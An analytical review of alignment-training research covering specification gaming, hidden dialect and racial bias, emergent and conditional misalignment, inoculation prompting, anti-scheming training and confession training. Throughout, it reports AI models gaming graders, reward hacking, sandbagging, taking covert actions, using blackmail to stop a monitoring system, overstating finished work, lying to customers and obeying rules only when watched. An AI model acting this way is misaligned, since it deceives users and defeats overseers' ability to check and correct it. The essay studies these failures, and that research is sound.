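I think this is good evidence against assuming that a fix for one fault will carry over to the other, but it comes from artificial cases. Africa and Mani induced the two faults in separate models, so they didn't observe them moving in opposite directions within one model. In the instruction-tuned Llama models, the average rise in sycophancy was close to zero, compared with about 20 points in the pretrained versions. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) also used the technique successfully against flattery. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to how the model behaves before the training. An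 ordinary model usually answers honestly when the user has expressed no view, and consistency training extends that honest answer to cases where the user has expressed one, but a thoroughly sycophantic model has no honest answer to extend.

Gaming also has a source largely unrelated to human approval. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight test settings in which a model could score well by doing something unintended. In one, a model has to summarise several articles, but one file is empty and the grading program checks only the format. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had read the program, invented a summary of the missing article. Every leading model they tested gamed the grading at least sometimes in most of the settings.

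They then compared four pairs of open models from before and after training for reasoning, which relies heavily on automatic checks of mathematics and code. Gaming rose by 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in coding tasks and 43% in the others, as one would expect if models learn to game from automatically graded code. Some of the models had also trained with reward models, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of automatic grading. But when a program does the grading, there is no rater to flatter, so a reward model that stopped favoring agreement would not remove the incentive to game.

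## Training that removes visible faults and leaves hidden ones

Preference training changes a model only through the answers it scores. If the training prompts include many direct questions about race but no job applications written in dialect, the model may learn to answer the questions well and still treat the applicants badly. Developers tend to test a model on prompts similar to its training prompts, so their tests can easily miss the remaining faults. Researchers have found this problem with racial bias, which is a present harm, and in models that turn malicious after a small amount of bad training, which is a proxy for AI systems acting against human control.

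### Explicit and implicit bias in Llama 3

Explicit bias is bias that a model shows when asked directly about a group. Implicit bias appears only indirectly, in associations or decisions. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) measured both in Meta's Llama 3 70B, comparing the pretrained model with the same model after alignment training.

The researchers wrote 9,232 prompts, matched for length and wording. In one explicit prompt, the model had to say how far it agreed that black is related to "revolver" and white to "wallet". In the implicit version, it had to pair the same words. Other prompts used pleasant and unpleasant traits, or words for guilt and innocence. An unbiased model would score 0% on the explicit prompts, by rejecting the statements, and 50% on the implicit ones, by pairing the words at random.

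| Llama 3 70B | Before alignment training | After | Unbiased score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit bias | 49.6% | 8.1% | 0% |
| Implicit bias | 64.1% | 91.4% | 50% |

Alignment training removed most of the bias that direct questions expose, but it increased the bias in the pairing task from moderate to nearly constant.

Sun and colleagues think the training made the model less likely to treat "black" and "white" as words about race. Two variations on the pairing task support this. When they replaced the words with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the aligned model's implicit bias was 38.5%, slightly below neutral. When they told the model that the words were colors, the bias was 93.6%, about the same as with no hint.

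They then looked for the same thing in the activations of the smaller Llama 3 8B. They ran a pairing prompt and copied the activations at the word "black" or "white". They pasted these into a second prompt, which asked whether a masked word referred to race or color, and recorded how much the probability of each answer changed. The difference between the two changes is what they call a race-blind score:

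$$r_{\text{blind}} = \Delta P_{\text{color}} - \Delta P_{\text{race}}$$

A positive score means the copied activations push the answer toward color. The aligned model scored 0.188, almost the same as the 0.189 it scored when the original prompt stated that the words were colors. When names replaced the two words, it scored −0.345, so it could still represent race when the context was clear. The pretrained model scored −0.022, so its activations pushed the answer toward neither reading.

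On this account, alignment training taught the model to be careful whenever the idea of race is active, but an ambiguous prompt never activates it. If so, activating the idea should reduce the bias. Sun and colleagues took activations from the phrase "Race: black and white" and substituted them into the pairing prompts. Implicit bias in the aligned 8B model fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. The model processes text in 32 successive steps called layers. The substitution worked best in the early layers and did little after layer 18.

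Fine-tuning the model on 431 examples that treat the two words as racial worked better, cutting implicit bias to 42.4%. Explicit bias also fell, from 61.1% to between 0.5% and 15.1%, depending on which layers the fine-tuning covered. The more familiar approach to debiasing does the reverse, removing race from a model's activations. When the fine-tuning covered the late layers or all layers, the model failed to give a usable answer about 17% of the time, compared with 0.7% before. The failure rate was 3.7% when it covered only the early layers.

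The experiment persuades me about the mechanism, but less about the size of the prejudice. In English, the color black is associated with guilt and menace in ways that are not all about race, and revolvers are often black. Sun and colleagues count a pairing as biased whenever someone could plausibly read it as racial. This rule is reasonable for text that people will read, but it means 91.4% is not the rate at which the model associates Black people with bad things. With names, which refer unambiguously to people, the aligned model showed a slight bias in the opposite direction.

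The repair was also tested on a model that only partly had the original problem. Llama 3 8B still showed explicit bias 61.1% of the time after alignment training, so its visible fault had not been fully removed. The study did not test restoring race in the 70B model, where the contrast between explicit and implicit bias is strongest.

### From associations to decisions about people

A word-association test shows that a link exists in the model and that the model will express it when forced to pair words. The test involves no person or decision, so it doesn't measure how often a landlord's screening software would turn somebody away. A real application contains much more information, which could outweigh a weak association, and a name in the file might make the model's output more cautious.

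Research on dialect comes closer to testing the decisions models make. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted a technique from the study of human prejudice, in which listeners judge the same content spoken in two dialects. They gave 12 models, the newest being GPT-4, short texts in African American English or standardised American English and asked about the speaker without mentioning race. Many texts came in pairs with the same meaning, such as "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up".

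The models associated African American English with adjectives such as "lazy", "stupid" and "dirty", and matched its speakers with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where a defendant's text was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in the dialect and 62.1% when it was not. For defendants described as guilty of murder, they chose the death penalty 27.7% of the time when the text was in the dialect and 22.8% when it was not.

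Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, its successor trained with human feedback. They rated the favorability of each model's top adjectives from −2 to 2. When the prompt asked openly about African Americans, favorability rose from 0.22 to 1.05. For speakers of the dialect, it went from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference that chance could explain. Human feedback therefore made the visible stereotypes more favorable but left the covert ones about the same. In Llama 3, however, implicit bias grew, so both studies show that alignment training misses hidden bias, but their results differ on whether it makes that bias worse.

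They attribute this to common feedback datasets, which have no examples that would train a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally. Preference training may also introduce bias. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found in *Rejected Dialects* that reward models often score African American texts below equivalent mainstream ones and match human preferences less accurately on the African American texts, by 4% on average.

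Later studies have found dialect bias in newer models, although they complicate the idea that the bias disappears once a prompt names the group. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues had three models, including DeepSeek-V3, rate 2,019 pairs of tweets on 12 traits. The bias was mostly small to moderate when a model rated each tweet separately. It grew when the model saw both together, by 52% on average in DeepSeek-V3. This matters for hiring, which usually involves ranking candidates against one another.

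In the side-by-side comparison, labelling the dialect made two of the three models more biased. Kondapally and colleagues present this as contradicting Hofmann, but Hofmann and colleagues asked about African Americans in general, whereas the later study labelled text that was still in dialect. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* also found that naming a dialect produced more bias than using it. Alignment training may have corrected little beyond the answers to direct questions about a racial group, leaving other forms of explicit bias in place.

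Kondapally and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B to give both tweets in a pair the same rating, using ratings the model had given to tweets one at a time. The bias shrank for about half the traits when the model rated tweets one at a time, but the results were inconsistent when it compared them side by side. Instructing models to reason step by step is no more reliable. *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026) found that it reduced dialect bias in Claude Haiku and Phi-4 Mini but increased it in Llama 3.2.

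Some of the measured effects are small. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tested ten open models on judgments about tenants, neighbors and roommates. For each adjective they computed

$$q = \text{score}(\text{adjective} \mid \text{dialect}) - \text{score}(\text{adjective} \mid \text{standard English})$$

where the score is the logarithm of the probability the model gives the adjective, adjusted for the adjective's length. A $q$ of 0.181, the average for Nigerian Pidgin and negative words about tenants, makes such a word about 20% more likely, since $e^{0.181}\approx 1.20$. That sounds like a lot, but swapping a trivial detail, such as whether the person likes red or blue, also moved the scores, and dialect moved them only modestly more.

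The models also assigned higher probabilities to both words in some pairs of opposites. Nigerian Pidgin made both "loud" and "quiet" more likely for a roommate, which looks more like unfamiliarity with the dialect than a coherent stereotype. Other results are harder to explain this way, such as "foreign" becoming more than twice as likely for a neighbor who writes in Pidgin. Abdullah and Orji note that they measured probabilities, not decisions.

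The German study, *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025), tested both associations and decisions. It found significant bias in 117 of 120 combinations in the decision task. On a scale where 0 is unbiased, GPT-5 Mini scored 0.91 on decisions involving the trait "uneducated" and 1.0 on the matching association. Associations and decisions can therefore be biased in the same direction, which makes an association test a sensible warning sign. But the decisions were hypothetical, and agreement in direction doesn't show how many applicants a given system would wrongly reject.

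### How bad training spreads

Research on emergent misalignment shows a similar gap between tested and untested behavior. Emergent misalignment is broad bad behavior that follows training on a narrow kind of bad example. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned models to answer coding requests with insecure code without warning the user. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment* that the models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

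Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. After training on incorrect advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank, among other things, when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than absurdly wrong advice.

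Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters during pretraining, so training it on bad advice, which a malicious character would give, makes it more like that character in general. They found an activation pattern, which they call a "toxic persona", that was active in every emergently misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it in ordinary GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed those answers.

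The same paper found that about 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, give a reason for caution about such quick repairs. In their experiments with Qwen2.5-14B, 40 examples of safe financial advice seemed to repair a misaligned model and even protect it against further bad training. But the safe answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when they matched the lengths, most of the apparent repair disappeared. They tested only one model, so their result doesn't overturn the OpenAI finding, but it shows that a repair can depend on a superficial feature such as answer length.

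### Three repairs and the prompts that defeat them

Dubiński and colleagues gave three repairs a harder test by repeating the usual questions in prompts that resembled the bad training data. They found what they call conditional misalignment, bad behavior that appears only when a prompt resembles the bad examples, so ordinary tests don't detect it.

The simplest repair is to dilute the bad training examples with good ones. Researchers trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation, then asked it eight questions, such as how to make a quick buck. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to ordinary prompts were misaligned. That rose to 22.3% when a system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) required the answer to be formatted as a Python string. For GPT-4.1, the figure was 31.2%. GPT-4o without this training gave no misaligned answers under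 the same instructions.

Dilution barely helped with these prompts. GPT-4o's rate was 25.0% when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture, and only slightly lower when it made up 20%. The trigger is also common, since programmers routinely ask for output in a code template.

A second experiment shows how well the model can separate contexts. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user said "I feel bored on a fishing trip" instead of mentioning a road trip.

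Dubiński and colleagues suggest that training on bad examples can make a model worse everywhere or only in contexts like those of the examples. Harmless data counteracts the general change, because a model that was malicious everywhere would predict the harmless answers badly. It does much less to prevent bad behavior confined to code, where nothing in the mixture contradicts it.

Training on harmless data afterwards worked far better than mixing it in. After 10,000 harmless conversations, GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers was near zero on ordinary prompts and 0.41% with the coding instructions. Dubiński and colleagues stress that the fault survived. I think the large improvement deserves equal emphasis, though even a rare malicious answer could matter in a system that handles millions of requests.

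The third repair, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction asking for the unwanted behavior to the training examples, then removes it when people use the model (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025, *Inoculation Prompting*). In the paper's simplest demonstration, all the training answers were in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained with "You always speak in Spanish" added to the examples answered in English once the instruction was removed, but still often wrote in capitals.

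According to Tan and colleagues, this happens because training changes a model more when an example is hard to predict. If the prompt already includes an instruction to answer in Spanish, a Spanish answer is easy to predict, so training on it does little to change the model's general behavior. Similarly, training on insecure code under the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment. An otherwise similar instruction that didn't mention any fault in the code had no such effect.

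Inoculation can fail because the model can tie the bad behavior to the instruction. Tan and colleagues noticed that telling an inoculated model it writes insecure code could bring the misalignment back. Dubiński and colleagues later found that harmless instructions could too, including "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI".

Their most extreme case used 90 training examples in which the answers matched Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the resulting model identified itself as Hitler 31% of the time when a prompt used the examples' distinctive format. Inoculation with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" reduced the rate to 1% or less in seven of ten training runs. Repeating that instruction after training raised the rate to nearly 100%, and even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" triggered the persona at substantial rates. A differently worded inoculation suppressed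 the persona in every run, and only instructions very similar to it brought the persona back.

Wording is a poor guide to which prompts are dangerous. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) tested inoculated versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. These models were misaligned 1.2% of the time by default and 48.1% under the inoculation prompt. Some of that 48.1% may be the models following instructions, since the prompt is a request for a malicious assistant. The researchers also measured how similar the activations produced by various prompts were to those from the inoculated training examples. This similarity correlated at 0.89 with how strongly a prompt brought the misalignment back, compared with 0.67 for similarity of the text. This is only a correlation, so changing the activations might not prevent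 the behavior.

The severity of the problem depends heavily on the model and the training data. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) repeated one of Dubiński's experiments, in which a model learns to give obviously false answers to trivia questions. With Qwen3-32B and a harmless cue, only 3 of 721 answers were misaligned, in line with the low rate Dubiński and colleagues had reported for that model. By contrast, in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), which used an invented word to mark the bad examples, every related cue raised misalignment, and prompts that negated the instruction often still brought out the bad behavior.

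This matters in practice because Anthropic uses inoculation prompting to train Claude. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic researchers reported in 2025 that the method cut emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75–90% in realistic reinforcement learning. The researchers tested the models without the inoculation prompt, so the figure doesn't measure how the models behave when they see a similar prompt again.

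Two features of realistic training seem to reduce misalignment. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on its own answers, as reinforcement learning does, its misalignment rate under the inoculation prompt was 11.6%, compared with 21.6% when they trained it on another model's answers. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate was 3.1% when the training data included written reasoning and 6.3% when they removed the reasoning from the same answers.

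The Anthropic work also includes a case of conditional misalignment that nobody created deliberately. After models learned to hack their rewards, ordinary safety training with human feedback reduced misalignment to zero in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the original misalignment remained in tests where the models acted as agents, using tools to carry out tasks. I consider this the most worrying of these results because both the training and the tests were close to normal practice.

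### A repair that changed only what the model said

Inoculation prompting requires control over the training prompts. *Shallow Beliefs* tested whether changing a model's beliefs beforehand could protect it in later training that developers did not control. Llama 3.3 70B was given about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses in their tests, then trained on 103 coding problems with faulty tests, where cheating was the way to score well.

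The model's answers suggested that it had accepted the idea. It spoke favorably of reward hacking, kept to that view in debates and when asked to criticise itself, and approved of its own cheating more than the original model did. But after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. On the study's combined score, where higher is worse, its training runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, while runs without the documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36. The tests included chances to frame a colleague for a violation and to use blackmail to stop the installation of a monitoring system.

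The documents had also raised misalignment on the blackmail test before any cheating began, possibly because the model treated the belief they taught as bad. The paper suggests a different explanation for the greater misalignment after the model learned to cheat: the documents strengthened the link between reward hacking and bad behavior that the model had acquired in pretraining. Similar documents did work when the researchers used them to create a new link between reward hacking and a preference for judging actions by their consequences, so overriding an existing link seems to be harder than creating a new one.

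Inoculation prompting prevented the wider misalignment in the same experiment, but the paper also cites a replication by the UK AI Security Institute that found no measurable benefit in other models. *Shallow Beliefs* covers one model and one training environment, so a larger or better-designed set of documents might succeed. Its results are still a clear reason not to take a model's answers about its values as evidence that a repair worked.

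### How far the comparison holds

In both literatures, good behavior depends on the context. Llama 3 answers carefully when a prompt is recognizably about race but shows implicit bias when it isn't. The repaired GPT-4o behaves well until a prompt resembles its bad training data. Testing Llama 3 only with direct questions about race, and GPT-4o only with ordinary chat, would miss these faults. Penalizing a model's written reasoning may also remove the signs of a fault without removing the fault itself.

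The faults can overlap in content. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code that users had requested for teaching purposes. The model appeared aligned on ordinary questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt also mentioned a class. It answered one such prompt about gender roles by saying that women belong in the kitchen. A test for misalignment can therefore detect open sexism. But none of these studies measured implicit bias and conditional misalignment in the same model, so they provide no evidence that repairing one would reduce the other.

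The faults also have different origins. Racial bias came from ordinary pretraining text, and researchers found it in models that people were already using, although its effect on real decisions is uncertain. In most of the misalignment experiments, researchers supplied the bad examples themselves, often in large proportions, so these studies mostly show what could go wrong if bad data got into training.

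Hidden bias is easier to look for than conditional misalignment, because testers know which groups face discrimination and can write prompts in their dialects. To find conditional misalignment, they would need to guess which examples in an enormous training set were bad and what they looked like. Kwon and colleagues' method could help rank suspicious prompts, but only if testers already have the inoculated examples to compare them with.

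Conditional misalignment is also different from scheming. The GPT-4o model in these experiments responded to a coding template, and nothing suggests that it was hiding its behavior from testers. Adding coding templates to a test would not expose a scheming model, because the model could still recognize that it was being tested.

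## Training models to be honest

The fixes described so far each targeted a particular fault, and some left it in place in situations where nobody was testing for it. Honesty training instead targets the concealment of faults. If a model accurately reports what it has done, including what it did badly, its remaining faults are easier to find.

### Why deception is the clearest shared target

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes the most common deception by AI systems today as simple, such as pretending to have completed a task. *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents, includes a case involving code from Tornado, an open-source web framework. The prompt called for quick delivery and included a warning that admitting the code was unmodified would lower the agent's evaluation. The agent understood the defect in the code but used limited test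 results to overstate how much it had finished. Someone who sees only the final report may then put faulty code into use.

Everyday deception in a more capable system could defeat supervision, because people correct AI agents largely based on what the agents report. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, gives this as a reason to measure such deception and adds that it may indicate a general tendency to put finishing the task ahead of safety. Misleading users and evading supervision can be closely related. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lists one case in which Claude falsely said it had tested work from end to end, and another in which it tried to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review.

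The argument that one fix would address both everyday overclaiming and strategic deception depends on whether they have a common cause. A model might claim to have finished a task because training rewarded answers that looked complete. Correcting that habit might have no effect on a model that deceives people to pursue a goal of its own.

Telling a model to be honest seems to do little to prevent false claims. *Trilemma* (2026) tested agents that pursued an employee's goal while under instructions to keep certain information confidential. When the researchers added a paragraph asking for honesty, 28 of 100 agents made false claims, compared with 30 without it. Some agents noted in their reasoning that a claim would be a contradiction, then decided it was defensible and made it anyway.

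### Deliberative alignment and covert actions

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deceptive behavior, tried something more intensive in 2025. Their target was covert actions, meaning the deliberate withholding or distortion of information that matters to the task, which they used as a proxy measure for scheming. Their method was deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about a written set of rules before it acts. In shortened form, the main rules were:

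1. Take no covert actions and do not deceive strategically.
2. Treat any instruction or pressure to do so as a violation of core policy.
3. Report breaches of the first rule.
4. When unsure whether something breaks these rules, assume that it does.
5. If you cannot satisfy the rules, refuse and alert someone.

Other principles required the model to share its reasoning and intentions with people, and ruled out excuses such as serving the greater good. OpenAI hoped that a model trained to think about the rules would apply them in new situations. Punishing deception alone could instead teach a model to avoid getting caught.

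Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) describes training on a narrow set of situations in which the model had an incentive to break a rule secretly. The 26 evaluations covered other kinds of misbehavior, including sabotage, reward hacking and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test), in settings from software engineering to corporate work. All of them made covert action useful without telling the model to take it. In one, OpenAI's o3 had to grade a transcript of itself sandbagging, after being told in the prompt that discovery would prevent its deployment.

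| | o3 before | o3 after | o4-mini before | o4-mini after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert actions | 13% | 0.4% | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Reasoning mentions being evaluated | 2.3% | 4.5% | 0.9% | 5.5% |

Covert actions fell about thirtyfold in both models, but the models also mentioned more often that they were being evaluated. Recognizing a test, called evaluation awareness, changes how a model behaves. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed remarks about a test from o3's written reasoning, and rarer when they inserted such remarks. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the models recognizing the test.

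The models' stated awareness of being evaluated can explain only part of the fall in covert actions. Even if o3 would have acted covertly in every case where the trained version mentioned an evaluation, that would account for only 4.5 of the 12.6 points. For o4-mini, the same assumption accounts for 5.5 of 8.4 points. Unstated awareness could explain more, and Anthropic reports that its own models do not always verbalize their awareness.

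Skipping honesty training would not avoid the problem. Apollo Research also compared early and late versions of a model from an experimental OpenAI training run that aimed only to improve capabilities. Mentions of being evaluated rose from 2.0% to 20.6%, a much larger increase than the anti-scheming training caused.

Apollo and OpenAI also tested whether anti-scheming training could correct a model that already had a bad goal. They first trained o4-mini to sabotage its successor, which made it more covert even in unrelated matters. Anti-scheming training then largely suppressed the sabotage, but further red-teaming still found cases of it. The researchers had not taught the model to resist correction, so a model trying to preserve its goal might be harder to fix.

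In a separate experiment, o4-mini received more capability training after the anti-scheming training. Covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%, still far below the original 8.7%, and the model became slightly more inclined to treat the rules as suggestions. In the remaining failures across the study, models sometimes reasoned about the rules and acted covertly anyway, and in a few cases they invented new rules. Apollo concluded that the method as studied would not be sufficient for future models.

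It is harder to establish why a model behaves well than whether it does. The researchers looked for the model's reasons in its chain of thought, but deliberative alignment trains the model to cite the rules there. OpenAI itself warns that reading the chain of thought works only when training does not optimize it. Reasoning that quotes the honesty rules is therefore weak evidence that the model is honest because of them.

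### The smaller fall in ordinary conversations

OpenAI also ran an internal test called Chat Deception, whose conversations are representative of how people use its products. They include cases where ChatGPT claims to have improved a user's code but has not. Anti-scheming training cut deception on this test from 31.4% to 14.2%. The test includes prompts that might elicit deception, so these figures don't estimate how often ChatGPT deceives people in general.

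Covert actions and deception of users both fell after the same training, which satisfies the first two parts of the three-part test. The difference in size is still a problem, because the improvement was thirtyfold in artificial scenarios but only about twofold in realistic conversations.

OpenAI says it does not fully understand the difference, and that the two results are not directly comparable because it measured them differently. It suggests evaluation awareness may be one factor. Artificial scenarios may contain more clues that they are tests. If so, the thirtyfold figure exaggerates how much less deceptive the model would be elsewhere.

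Another possibility is that rules against strategic deception do little about careless overclaiming. A model may tell a user that its code works without checking whether the statement is misleading, and so never apply the rules. The thirtyfold figure could then be accurate for covert action, but the training would do less for users. These explanations have very different implications for catastrophic risk, and the published results do not show which is right.

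### Honesty under commercial pressure

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (August 2026) measured a more specific present harm, in which companies' agents deny customers what they are owed. Its 112 cases include refunds, insurance claims and debt collection. In each case, the model must first answer a neutral question to show that it can correctly state what the customer is owed, which makes ignorance a less likely explanation for a later false denial. The model then deals with a simulated customer under instructions that favor the company but never tell it to lie.

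Under this commercial pressure, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 almost never lied, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in more than half of the cases. Without the incentive, reported rates of false claims were 2.1% or lower.

The researchers then tried several kinds of honesty training on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. Some rewarded dialogues in which the customer received what they were owed, and others rewarded dialogues in which a grading model found no lies.

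| Training method | What it rewarded | Lying before | Lying after | 95% interval for the change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Customer received what was owed | 51% | 40% | −18 to −3 |
| Direct preference optimization | Customer received what was owed | 51% | 45% | −14 to +2 |
| Online reinforcement learning | Customer received what was owed | 51% | 49% | −10 to +6 |
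| Supervised fine-tuning | No lie detected | 47% | 45% | −11 to +6 |
| Direct preference optimization | No lie detected | 47% | 46% | −10 to +7 |

Lying fell slightly after every version of the training, but only the first version had a clear effect. In one case, a customer wanted a card refund for a charging station that had arrived without its power adapter. The original model invented a rule that allowed only store credit. After the successful training, the model refunded the card without making a false claim.

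The successful version rewarded fair treatment of the customer, not honesty as such. Fine-tuning on dialogues free of detected lies had no clear effect on how often the model lied, but it raised the share of lies that succeeded from 41% to 76% in conversations without a commercial incentive. A lie usually counted as successful if the customer failed to detect it and didn't get what they were owed. A test that only counted lies would have missed this increase. Fine-tuning that selected for lies raised the share to 77%, so the cause was probably the fine-tuning on these dialogues, not the attempt to make the model honest.

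These results are weak evidence of what a leading developer could achieve with far more data and a better model. The researchers also tried two kinds of honesty training on Qwen3.5-27B. Lying fell from 21% to 17–18%, a difference that could be due to chance. They did not test whether any of the trained models became less prone to scheming.

### Rewards that cover only watched behavior

Developers can reward honesty only in situations they can examine. If a model can tell when someone is watching, it may learn to behave well only then. *Training Natural Schemers* (Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar problem by rewarding a model for obeying business rules that under-serve users.

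The experiment used three tasks. In the first, a sales agent had to push the paid plan on customers better suited to the free plan. In the second, a coding agent had to skip fixing errors for customers who did not pay. In the third, the model had to withhold its own answers to questions about biology and cybersecurity. A file showed whether each session was monitored, and all training sessions were monitored. A model therefore earned the same reward whether it always obeyed or obeyed only when monitored.

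| Task | Gap between watched and unwatched compliance, before training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Selling the paid plan | 10 points | 95 points |
| Skipping code fixes | 1 point | 61 points |
| Withholding answers | 18 points | 43 points |

The model's written reasoning changed too. In watched sessions where it obeyed, it connected its obedience to being watched 2–26% of the time before this training, depending on the task, and 92–100% of the time afterwards. In one example, it reasoned that if a reviewer saw it break the sales rule, the company might take it out of service, and future customers would lose its help.

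But this tendency also depended on four traits that the researchers had already given the model, Kimi K2.6. It aimed to maximize the help it gave to everyone over time, treated rules as a means to an end, judged risks by their probability instead of avoiding them, and knew how oversight worked. After the same reward training, a control model without these traits showed no such gap in two of the three tasks. In the third, a sales task, its gap ranged from 6 to 39 points across four runs. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues attribute this gap to the control model still learning to follow the policy and not yet obeying it in unwatched sessions.

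The experiment therefore shows that training can amplify a tendency to behave differently when unwatched, even if the reward doesn't favor that behavior, but it doesn't show that ordinary training would produce the tendency. The control model also had much less training beforehand, which may explain some of the difference. The researchers chose the wording of the requests partly because it brought out the reasoning they wanted to study.

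The gap may also be temporary. With more training, it shrank in one run of the coding task and in all four runs of the withholding task, disappearing or nearly disappearing in three of those four. It mostly persisted in the sales task. The effect did not carry over to an independent test in which a spreadsheet contains a recommendation to replace the model. In that test, misreporting fell from 13% before the reward training to between 4.5% and 11% after it.

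Ordinary tests might not catch such a model. Its scores on standard measures of truthfulness and sycophancy did not change, although it did worse on MASK, a benchmark of honesty under pressure. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues doubt that these results would have led a developer to reject it.

In this experiment, the model treated users better when it was not watched, recommending the cheaper plan, fixing the errors and answering the questions. Making it obey whether or not it was watched would improve its score on a proxy for scheming but leave users worse off. The check for worsening should detect this kind of conflict. The experiment did not test honesty training, but it gives developers a good reason to compare watched and unwatched behavior after any training that rewards only what they can see.

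### Rewarding the admission of mistakes

Another approach ensures that a model does not lose reward for admitting misbehavior. In OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), the model first answers as usual, then receives an instruction to write a confession. In it, the model lists every requirement the answer should have met, states whether the answer met them, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the answer.

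OpenAI's Boaz Barak and colleagues, quoted by Willison (2026), compare this to an "anonymous tip line" where informants can turn themselves in and keep the proceeds. The idea is that ordinary training combines many aims, so a convincing cover-up can score well, whereas a confession has only one aim. OpenAI also expects the truth to be easier to support with evidence than an invented story.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehavior. In one, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It labeled the sentences "(12)" and "(18)" although the counts were wrong, then stated in its confession that it had not met the requirement.

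On average, the model misbehaved and failed to confess 4.4% of the time. This appears to be a share of all answers, so if half of them were bad, about 9% of the bad ones would go unconfessed.

The most encouraging result came from training with a deliberately weak grader. The model learned to exploit the grader in its main answers, and their true accuracy fell. The same grader scored the confessions, yet they became more accurate, apparently because admitting the exploit was the easiest way to score well. This is some evidence that a model can keep reporting honestly even when training makes its other behavior worse.

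Confessions reveal bad behavior but do not prevent it. They help a user only if somebody acts on them, for instance by warning the user that a task is unfinished. OpenAI found that most missed confessions came from genuine confusion, such as the model not realizing it had made a mistake. That is reassuring about the model it tested, but it does not show whether a model with a strong reason to hide something would confess. OpenAI describes the work as a proof of concept with limited data and computation.

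*Spilling the Beans* (2025) uses a similar idea, but its training task is less like the behavior it is meant to reveal. It starts with 385 high-school questions and trains a model to say truthfully whether its previous answer was correct. The aim is for a model used to admitting simple factual errors to also report a hidden objective when asked. However, admitting a wrong answer has no downside for the model, whereas revealing a hidden objective could prevent the model from achieving it.

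### Honesty in the models released in 2026

Reports on newer models show improvements in everyday honesty. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on varied examples of how to apply its written principles, and penalized cheating and unauthorized actions. In coding tasks chosen to elicit dishonesty, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. When a search tool was unavailable, Sol failed to say so ten times as often. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of any honesty training.

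OpenAI also replayed 54,218 tasks from its own staff's use of its coding agent. A monitor flagged serious misbehavior, which includes more than deception, 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the tasks and Sol's in 2.8%. But when OpenAI excluded tasks where either model's reasoning did so, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Awareness expressed in the reasoning is therefore unlikely to explain the improvement, though unexpressed awareness still could.

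Apollo's tests of Astra are harder to interpret. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But across Apollo's tests, Astra expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41–51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning it was allowed. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence either way. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that OpenAI used only three evaluations to compare how often Astra and Sol reason about their grading.

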